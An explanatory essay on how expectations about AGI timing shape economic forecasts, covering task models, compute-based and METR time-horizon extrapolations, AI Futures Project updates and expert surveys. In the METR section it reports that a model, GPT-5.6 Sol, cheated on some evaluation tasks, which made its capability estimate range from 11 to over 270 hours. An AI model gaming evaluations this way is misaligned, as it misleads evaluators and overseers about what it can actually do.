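# How expectations about the timing of AGI shape economic forecasts of labour substitution and compute costs

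## What does an AGI date do in an economic forecast?

Economists who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) estimate how much faster output will grow because of it, which jobs machines will take over and what will happen to wages. Each forecast depends on an assumption, often unstated, about the year by which machines will be able to do all the work that people do. AI that can do this is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI).

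The world economy has recently grown about 3 percent a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects fourteen forecasts of AI's effect on economic growth. In the lowest, by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, AI adds 0.07 percentage points a year. In the highest, from the research group Epoch AI's GATE model, the world economy is growing 30 percent a year by 2035. Over ten years, Acemoglu's forecast would make the economy 0.7 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Ten years of 30 percent growth would make it nearly fourteen times its starting size.

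Twelve of the fourteen forecasts are at or below 2.8 points of extra growth. The other two are 18 percent, from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and GATE's 30 percent. Cunningham (2025), in *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, lists these two as the only concrete economic forecasts of AGI known to the author. Acemoglu's calculation, and a higher one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in effect hold AI's abilities fixed at their level at the time of writing. The gap between 2.8 and 18 therefore mostly separates forecasts that include an AGI date from those that don't.

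The low cluster is also weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the forecasts in it borrow from each other. Economists writing for the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund applied Acemoglu's method to Europe. The Bank for International Settlements assumed rather than estimated its productivity gain of 1.5 points a year, citing Goldman Sachs and one other earlier forecast. The highest forecasts borrow too. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, benchmarks its most extreme scenario against Korinek and Suh and GATE, among others. Imas points out in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that every forecast in Cunningham's running collection is positive.

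### Four forecasts in one number

A forecast such as "1.5 percent by 2035" combines a guess about when AI will gain particular capabilities with guesses about what it will cost to run, how widely firms will use it and how the rest of the economy will respond.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, published a 2025 estimate that can be split into separate assumptions. As Cunningham summarises it, 42 percent of jobs are exposed, meaning that AI could do at least half of their tasks. Only 23 percent of exposed tasks are worth automating, which leaves about a tenth of GDP affected. The saving in labour costs is 25 percent now and rises to 40 percent over the coming decades, and 40 to 50 percent of workers use the technology by the end of the first decade. Multiplying a tenth by a saving of 30 percent and by 45 percent in use gives about 1.35 percent,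 close to the 1.5 percent of extra GDP that the group published for 2035. This reconstruction is crude, but it shows that someone who expects very capable AI that few firms adopt can arrive at the same total as someone who expects mediocre AI in every office.

Some economic forecasts don't use an AGI date. Goldman Sachs estimates that AI will add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for ten years, but it counts those years from widespread adoption and doesn't fix the year when they start. By its reading, past productivity booms began about twenty years after the breakthroughs behind them.

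Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, traces the whole spread in forecasts to three disputes: whether AI will master work whose quality is hard to check, whether regulation and liability will hold back its use, and whether it can automate research. The list is good but omits the cost of running AI. Shenk also says Acemoglu's and Korinek's figures differ 25-fold, but this compares Acemoglu's ten-year total (0.71 percent) with Korinek's annual rate (18 percent). When both are expressed as annual rates, they differ about 250-fold.

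### AGI in 2035, but which AGI?

Writers who give the same year for AGI may define it differently. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, define it in their abstract as AI that can perform all tasks humans can perform, but in their introduction they limit this to *cognitive* tasks. Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, insists that AGI must be able to do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a much lower standard, the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning and memory. OpenAI's GPT-5 model of 2025 scored 57 percent on that scale, and a system could score 100 percent without being able to do physical work such as mending a pipe.

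In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) assigns each kind of work a number, α, which is the amount of compute (computing resources, measured by the arithmetic operations they can perform) that a machine needs to do what a person does in a unit of time. If α is infinite, no machine can do the work. Each kind of work has its own date when α becomes finite, and AGI arrives on the last of these dates, when α is finite for all work, including physical work.

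By this definition, AGI means knowing how to do all work by machine, even if there aren't yet enough chips to do it. Restrepo stresses that this makes automating all work feasible, but not necessarily sensible. The definition covers even therapy, where patients may prefer a human being. Restrepo argues that enough extra compute could make up for the missing human touch, so therapy has a high α. AGI in this sense could arrive in 2030 and still leave most people in their jobs for years.

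Transformative AI is a different idea because it is defined by its effects. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) follow Holden Karnofsky in defining it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in much less time. They also list other thresholds, including output growth of 30 percent a year. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that the later version of their agenda sets the threshold at productivity growth three to five times its historical average. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) complained in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* that people used the term ambiguously, and people still do. Korinek's NBER research summary, also titled *The Economics of Transformative AI*, applies the term to AI that masters all cognitive work, which other authors would call AGI.

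If transformative AI is defined by 30 percent growth, then a date for it is already an economic forecast, and using that date as evidence that AI will cause fast growth is circular. A date for AGI leaves open whether AI will cause fast growth.

Counting tasks does not fully solve the problem either, because the list of human tasks changes as machines take them over. One proposed milestone is AI that can do 80 percent of the tasks in 80 percent of jobs, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues observe that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 percent of what people did for work in 1800.

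### The task model

Most of the economics in this field rests on one framework. The task model treats all production as a collection of tasks, and for each task a firm compares the cost of using a worker with the cost of using a machine and picks the cheaper. Tasks move to machines when AI improves or when machines get cheaper, as *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains. Korinek and Suh write total output *Y* as

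$$Y = A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here *i* ranks tasks by difficulty for a machine, *y(i)* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, Φ describes how many tasks there are at each level of difficulty, and *A* is general productivity. Machines and people can both do tasks below a threshold *I*, and for those tasks *y(i)* is the sum of what each contributes. Only people can do the tasks above it. Progress in AI raises *I*, and AGI means that *I* has passed the hardest task.

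The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Suppose an economy consists of two equally weighted tasks, drawing plans and laying bricks. One machine draws and one worker lays bricks, and together they produce one unit of output. With ten machines drawing and still one worker laying bricks, output rises to only 1.82 if σ is 0.5, and adding more machines can never bring it to 2, because plans are little use without bricks. If σ is 2, output rises to 4.33.

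The labour share, the fraction of income that goes to workers, starts at 50 percent in both cases. It rises to 91 percent when σ is 0.5, since the bricklayer is now the scarce resource, and falls to 24 percent when σ is 2. Korinek and Suh generally assume a σ below one.

If σ stays at 0.5 but the machines can also lay bricks, the economy has eleven interchangeable workers, ten of them machines, divided evenly between the tasks. Output rises from 1.82 to 5.5, but the human share of income falls from 91 percent to 9 percent, and the wage falls by 70 percent.

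The economy gained no machines or workers in that last step, so the whole increase is a rise in total factor productivity, meaning output per combined unit of labour and capital. RAND, the research organisation, describes such a rise as the growth left unexplained after accounting for hours worked and the capital stock. The earlier rise from 1 to 1.82 came from more machines, which economists call capital deepening. Forecasts of AI's effect on total factor productivity exclude capital deepening, which is one reason they tend to be lower than forecasts for GDP.

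The model's output forecast also depends on how AGI is defined, because "AGI by 2035" can mean machines that do only cognitive tasks or machines that do physical tasks too. One of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection, by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek, puts cognitive work at about 60 percent of the economy, measured by wages. If that is also the share of tasks and σ stays at 0.5, Korinek and Suh's formulas cap output at 6.25 times its level before any automation, even when machines do unlimited cognitive work and every person moves to the physical 40 percent. If AGI covers physical tasks as well, output has no such cap.

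One objection is that technology creates new jobs, which a fixed list of tasks cannot show. Korinek and Suh reply that new jobs combine existing elements in new ways. Prompt engineering, or writing instructions for AI, consists of setting a goal, writing, reading and judging, all of which people already did. Their reply seems right if tasks are defined very narrowly, but nobody has a list that detailed, so it is hard to test. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) avoids the issue by treating each rise in the threshold as net of any new human tasks.

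### Where the date enters

The arrival date first determines the share of tasks that machines can do, including in the years before AGI arrives. Suppose machines can do 20 percent of tasks in 2026 and the share rises linearly to 100 percent when AGI arrives. In 2031 the share will be 100 percent if AGI arrives that year, 40 percent if it arrives in 2046 and 30 percent if it arrives in 2066. A forecast for 2031 therefore depends on when its author expects AGI, even if that date is decades later and the forecast doesn't mention it.

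The date also determines how much time there is to build data centres, robots and other capital before AGI arrives. In the bricklayer example, if machines become able to do the job while the economy still has only one machine, output stays at exactly 1 and the wage does not change. In Korinek and Suh's illustrations, going from no automation to full automation doubles output when capital and labour are equal, and multiplies it by eleven when there is ten times as much capital as labour. If AGI arrives early, there may be few machines to run it on, so the price and supply of compute belong in the same forecast as the date.

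An expected AGI date can also change what people do beforehand. A household that expects to be much richer in ten years has less reason to save now, and a company may order chips before the software that will need them exists. Korinek and Suh's model includes some of this, since its household plans its saving based on the whole future path of automation. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* doesn't model household saving or how capital adjusts over time, so a date could affect its results only by changing the share of tasks automated.

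Some models take the date as an input. Korinek and Suh assume full automation in five or twenty years, following the range that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. According to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, the organisers of a 2025 conference on transformative AI told contributors to assume that the technology already exists. GATE instead calculates a date from how much society chooses to spend on compute. Because Korinek and Suh assume their dates, their 18 percent figure is not evidence that AGI is near.

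When economists disagree about growth after AGI, it is often unclear whether they disagree about its date or its effects. *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises a 2026 article by Charles Jones, who accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly but expects only a modest addition to growth in the medium term. That sounds like a disagreement about effects, but Cunningham reads several papers that predict modest growth because of production bottlenecks as disagreements about timing. If some step still needs a person, then AGI, in the sense of AI that can do everything, has not arrived. Cunningham's own calculation starts from AI that can replace workers everywhere and doubles the effective workforce every year. In a standard model where labour earns two thirds of income, that raises output by 59 percent in the first year,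 before any growth in capital (the draft says a third, which is a slip). Economists who reject that number may doubt the model or doubt that such AI will exist within their forecast period, and readers can't tell which from a growth rate alone.

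## How are arrival dates calculated from compute and capability trends?

Arrival dates that aren't simply assumed mostly come from extrapolation. A forecaster picks a measurable quantity that has grown at a fairly steady rate, decides what level of it would mean that AGI (or some earlier milestone) exists, and works out when the trend gets there. If the quantity stands at $X_0$ today, doubles every $T$ months and has to reach $X^*$, the date is

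$$t^* = t_{\text{today}} + T\,\log_2\frac{X^*}{X_0}$$

Forecasters have applied this formula, or something close to it, to training compute, the length of tasks that models can finish, and the speed-up that programmers get from AI. They can roughly measure today's level and the doubling time. The target $X^*$ is a guess because no AGI exists to measure, and it accounts for most of the uncertainty in their dates.

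### Compute anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report on transformative AI (TAI), *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Cotra asked how much compute training a transformative model would take, and when someone would be able and willing to pay for it.

Cotra used biology to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AGI, since there was no such model to examine. The lowest estimate was the computation that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, around $10^{24}$ operations. The highest was all the computation that animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution, around $10^{41}$. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which were based on how much training a neural network with roughly the brain's computing power would need. Cotra then projected the price of compute, the efficiency of training software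 and the most anyone would spend on one model, and used these to calculate the probability that the budget would buy enough compute in each year. The median arrival date was about 2050.

Cotra assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years, that better software would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending would double every two years until it became a noticeable share of GDP. Together, these trends double effective compute about 1.3 times a year. The lowest and highest estimates of the compute required differ by 17 powers of ten, or about 56 doublings, so the choice of anchor alone can move the date by more than forty years. In 2022 Cotra brought the median forward to about 2040, partly because the forecast used a less demanding milestone, AI that can automate research. In a public discussion in late 2023, Cotra used another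 milestone, the automation of nearly all remote work, and put it about thirteen years away.

An arrival date calculated this way already assumes a future path for the price of compute. Suppose the target is ten million times the compute that the largest budget buys today, which is about 23 doublings. At 1.3 doublings a year, reaching it takes 18 years. If compute stops getting cheaper and the other two trends continue, it takes 26. An economist who takes the date from this method and the price of running AI from another source may therefore be assuming two different price paths for the same chips.

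### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems, tracks what models can do instead of what it costs to train them. Its researchers have skilled people do a set of tasks, record how long each one takes, and then run AI models on the same tasks. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to the decline:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

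Here *t* is the time a person needs for a task, *p* is the model's chance of completing it, and β describes how sharply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a person takes, and the model may finish a one-hour task in minutes.

METR's first paper on this, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, tested 13 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 170 tasks, according to Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025). No existing benchmark was easy enough for the oldest models and hard enough for the newest, so METR combined three. One consisted of 66 snippets of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, and another had problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally,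 A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. GPT-2, from 2019, completed no task that took people more than a minute, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a time horizon of 59 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months, and METR projected that it would reach a working month (167 hours) between late 2028 and early 2031.

The doubling time has since come down. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, it is still about 196 days over the whole period. For models since 2023, it is 165 days on the old tasks and 131 days on the new ones. Some of the apparent acceleration therefore depends on METR's choice of tasks, and the uncertainty range for the old figure (129 to 211 days) just includes the new one. *METR time horizons now 10x year* accepts the faster pace but predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027. It argues that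 reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries problems and developers reinforce whatever worked, can't keep expanding so quickly once it takes up a sizable share of compute spending.

So far, forecasters who expected slower progress have done badly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* recounts a forecast that the longest time horizon of any model would be 24 hours at the end of 2026, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

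That 12-hour figure is very rough. METR's confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little to set an upper limit on its ability (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more (Metavert, *METR Benchmarking*). In June METR gave up on producing a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

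*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest release, came out on 20 November. It adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Results were much worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

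### From a horizon to a date

Claude Opus 4.6 gives a convenient starting point of 12 hours in early February 2026. A working month of 167 hours is 3.8 doublings away from that, and a working year of about 2,000 hours is 7.4 doublings away. Two doubling times, the recent four months and the original seven, give these dates:

| Horizon | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
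| Working month (167 hours) | May 2027 | April 2028 | 0.9 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | July 2028 | May 2030 | 1.8 years |

Each further doubling adds three months to the gap between the fast and slow dates. The starting point matters about as much as the pace. If the true starting horizon was 5 hours, it reaches a working year in December 2028 at the fast pace and February 2031 at the slow one. If it was 66 hours, those dates become September 2027 and December 2028.

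These differences are small by the standards of economic forecasting. Anyone who believes that a one-year horizon means AGI would have to expect AGI by about 2031 on any of these numbers. The main disagreement is about whether a one-year horizon does mean AGI.

### Why a horizon is not a job

Wiblin (2026) gives several reasons for caution in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, and the formulas above show how far some of them would shift the estimated arrival date.

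An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a model that is reliable, with much better than even odds of success. If β is 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 2,000 hours succeeds 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 20 hours. Reaching 99 percent on year-long tasks would take another 6.6 doublings, which is a little over two years at the fast pace and nearly four at the slow one. Even this may be optimistic, because the curve treats failure as a matter of chance. Wiblin quotes a METR rule of thumb that models facing tasks at their 50 percent horizon always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. More attempts help only with the tasks that a model sometimes completes.

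The people METR timed were also unfamiliar with each piece of software. Wiblin suggests that an employee who knew the code might need as little as a tenth of the time in some cases. Dividing every horizon by ten delays the projected arrival date by 3.3 doublings, or between one and two years.

The difference between test tasks and ordinary work is harder to convert into months. METR's tasks are nearly all in software, machine learning and computer security, where a program can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so they are probably what AI does best. Lee notes that workplace tasks depend on other tasks and other people, that it may not be clear what needs doing, and that colleagues may disagree about whether someone did it well. In 2025, METR's researchers rated their tasks for messiness and found that models did worse on the messier ones but were improving on them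 about as fast as on the others. This is a decent reason to expect messy work to follow the same trend with a delay, but even the messiest tasks in that set were much less messy than running a department.

Second Thoughts concludes that the 2025 study provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts. That still seems mostly right. The task model requires an estimate of the share of all work that machines can do, while a horizon is a single number for software work. Converting it into a share requires knowing how difficult the economy's other tasks are compared with software, which nobody has measured. But building better AI takes software work, so AI with a long horizon in software could bring forward the date when machines can do everything else.

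### When AI speeds up AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to include that effect through a feedback loop in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). AI systems and human programmers supply coding labour, which researchers combine with compute to run experiments. The experiments improve the software, which raises effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency). More effective compute yields more capable AI, which supplies more coding labour. As this feedback strengthens, the doubling time *T* in the simple formula shrinks instead of staying constant.

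The first milestone in the model is the Automated Coder, which is reached when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second-to-last is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group treats this milestone as AGI, though the definition excludes physical work.

The group originally set the target for the Automated Coder as a METR time horizon, which made the date sensitive to assumptions about how the horizon grows. The horizon may not grow at a constant rate even if effective compute does. People who can manage a month-long project can often manage a year-long one, so each doubling may be easier than the last. Suppose ten doublings remain and the next takes four months. If all of them take four months, the wait is 40 months. If each takes 10 percent less time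 than the one before, the wait is 26 months, and if each takes 10 percent more, it is 64. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that the corresponding setting in the AI Futures model could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note's alternative model uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and predicts that AI will do 99 percent of AI research and development in about 2032.

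The AI Futures Project has largely conceded the point. The latest version of its forecast, from August 2026, adds two other ways to set the target and gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the group extrapolates uplift minus one. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would have an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and points to May 2028.

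The arrival date depends less on the target with this method. Raising the required uplift from 20 to 32, the median figure in the full model, adds less than four months. The uncertainty is instead in today's value, which comes largely from engineers' self-reports. Estimates in Anthropic's staff surveys rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, while an experiment by METR found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 moves the date to May 2029, and starting from 1.04 moves it to spring 2030. Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time is also a compromise between the survey data, which suggest about three and a half months, and colleagues' impressions of slower growth. At three and a half months, the date would be November 2027.

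The group's other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but its current growth can't last. Wiblin calculates that if Anthropic kept growing as it did in the first half of 2026, its revenue would equal world GDP in early 2028. The AI Futures Project assumes that revenue growth will slow from about tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

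All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the group considers somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the targets in all three cases, and horizons, uplift and revenue all rise when the same handful of companies release better coding models. A general slowdown in AI progress would make all three dates wrong.

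AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and co-author Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the group's dates slightly earlier again. A third author, Brendan Halstead, gives a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035, having lowered the model's estimates of 70 and nearly 90 percent to allow for what it might be missing. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for full automation of AI research. A reader commenting on the August update put Kokotajlo's median for AI at the level of top experts less than two and a half years away, or by early 2029.

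The April dates changed partly because of data and partly because of judgment. Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time of METR's horizon from five and a half months to four after new models stayed on the fast trend. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon that an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. With a constant four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months. Lifland's median for top-expert AI moved later during 2025, from 2031 to 2035, then came forward by about a year and a half in April 2026.

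Economists could easily miss that the August dates also apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and no government slows it down. Someone who uses mid-2028 as the expected date in a growth model is assuming that regulation won't delay AI, and is also treating a date for automating programming at one company as a date for automating work in general.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

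Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from about 40 benchmarks, including some outside software. It estimates a difficulty for each test and an ability for each model, so old and new models can be scored on the same scale even if they never took the same tests. According to Wiblin, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, and has risen two to three times as fast since the first reasoning models arrived in September 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

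In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the index at 161, rising 15 points a year. On 11 November Epoch's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, against 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, that 13-point rise would have taken just over ten months instead of three. A few strong releases close together can produce such a jump without a lasting change in the trend. However, The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's internal version of the index has also risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before.

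If the top score rises by 15 points a year, the best model in November 2030 would score 234. Nobody knows what a model with that score could do, because the index has no point marked AGI. The AI Futures Project deals with this by linking the index to revenue, which has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points. It then guesses how much an AI company would earn once it had an Automated Coder, which is also unknown.

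In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's staff. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the index, but none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

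## Which dates do experts give, and what evidence divides early from late forecasts?

Surveys ask AI researchers when they expect machines to match people, which avoids having to choose a target level for a trend. The answers draw on whatever respondents know about the field but also depend heavily on the wording of the question.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led the best-known series of expert surveys. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), she and her colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 answered. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they said exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778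 respondents.

Some respondents instead gave a date for "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. In 2023, 774 people answered that version. The combined forecasts reached a 50 percent chance in these years:

| Survey | Machines better at every task | Every occupation automatable |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
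| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Experts' dates vary widely. In 2023, their combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2027, and a 10 percent chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2037.

The two columns contradict each other. Occupations are made of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply can also do every job, yet the date for occupations is about 70 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because respondents to the occupations question were told to think about feasibility and to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage, such as jury service.

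The most likely explanation is what respondents had in mind when they answered. Before giving a date for all occupations, they estimated when four particular ones would be automated (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then thought of a job that would be among the last to go. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone considering "every task". Grace's group has also found that people give later dates when they estimate the probability for a set year than when they name the year for a set probability. An economist who wants a survey date for AGI can take 2047 or 2116 from the same survey, and neither looks like a firmly held belief. The date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

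*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey that used an easier milestone, in which machines had to beat the median paid worker at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks rather than all of them. The combined forecast was 2060, almost the same as the 2016 survey's date for all tasks. Respondents may have expected machines to master the last tenth of tasks right after the others, but more likely they didn't read the definition closely.

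Survey forecasts also depend on who responds. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), Toby Walsh examined an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. Of its 170 respondents, 72 had attended a conference on AGI and only 29 were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The conference group was also the most willing to take part.

Grace's definitions require machines to do the work "more cheaply" than human workers, whereas Restrepo's AGI arrives when people know how to do all work by machine at any price. Grace's respondents therefore had to include a forecast of the price of compute in their dates. An economist who adds a further delay to those dates for high computing costs would be counting the costs twice.

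### Dates from forecasters in late 2026

Grace's 2023 survey predates the reasoning models of late 2024, and forecasting platforms and small panels update much faster. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, the median date for the main AGI question was 2031 at the end of 2024. That question requires one system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a complicated model car and do well on tests of knowledge and programming, but a system that did all of this could still perform poorly in a job.

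The AI Futures Project's forecasters give some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027. At that point, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Like the group's earlier forecasts, these assume no deliberate slowdown and exclude manual work.

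In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. A METR report on how fast Anthropic was improving its models changed their minds most. The simple extrapolations in the November update give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The group's full model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate.

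Other people who follow the field closely are a little more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) that staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, interviewed by the consultancy Gladstone AI, expected AI to start improving itself in earnest within 3 to 12 months.

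### Patel's case for 2030

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers and executives for a podcast, once told the Limitless Podcast that AGI had a 60 percent chance of arriving by 2040. Early in 2026, Patel still thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

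Much of the argument comes from mathematics. In 2024 models could solve almost no high-school competition problems. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 an OpenAI system solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI research hardly needs these abilities, because companies want training methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why, and can find many of them by persistently testing and combining existing ideas.

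Patel also cites figures on how much AI companies use their own models. Claude led more than 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, daily use of coding agents among the heaviest-using tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 during the summer. These figures show that researchers find AI useful, but a company can hand over a quarter of its work to AI without improving its models any faster.

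Extending automation from AI research to every other field is the more speculative step. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel says that a system like GPT-6 cannot yet automate all white-collar work and that models still lack basic learning abilities that people have. The 2030 date therefore depends on automated researchers fixing that weakness quickly.

### Erdil's case for 2040

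Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation in a discussion with Kokotajlo that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. They disagree mainly about the likelihood of a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement speeds up the next. Erdil describes this as something like ten years of progress in six months and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance within three years. Kokotajlo gives it more than 50 percent.

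If the loop fizzles out early, progress continues to depend on new data centres, experiments and data, which take years to build up. Nathan Lambert, who trains open language models, takes a related view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). Lambert agrees that AI will be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years, but thinks this will make experiments much easier without dramatically changing the nature of the resulting models.

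Patel and Erdil could both be right. AI could match the best experts in every field in 2030, and full automation could still take until 2040 because building the robots and data centres takes time. They also disagree less than their medians suggest. Patel reports that Erdil gives about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. An economist who relied on Erdil's median and left AGI out of a forecast for 2030 would be ignoring a one-in-five chance of an event that could make the forecast wrong.

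### Has AI research already sped up?

The AI Futures Project and Patel both rely on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They are confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone.

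Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own doubts about the estimate. Its capability index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on other work. Growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR considered this very weak evidence.

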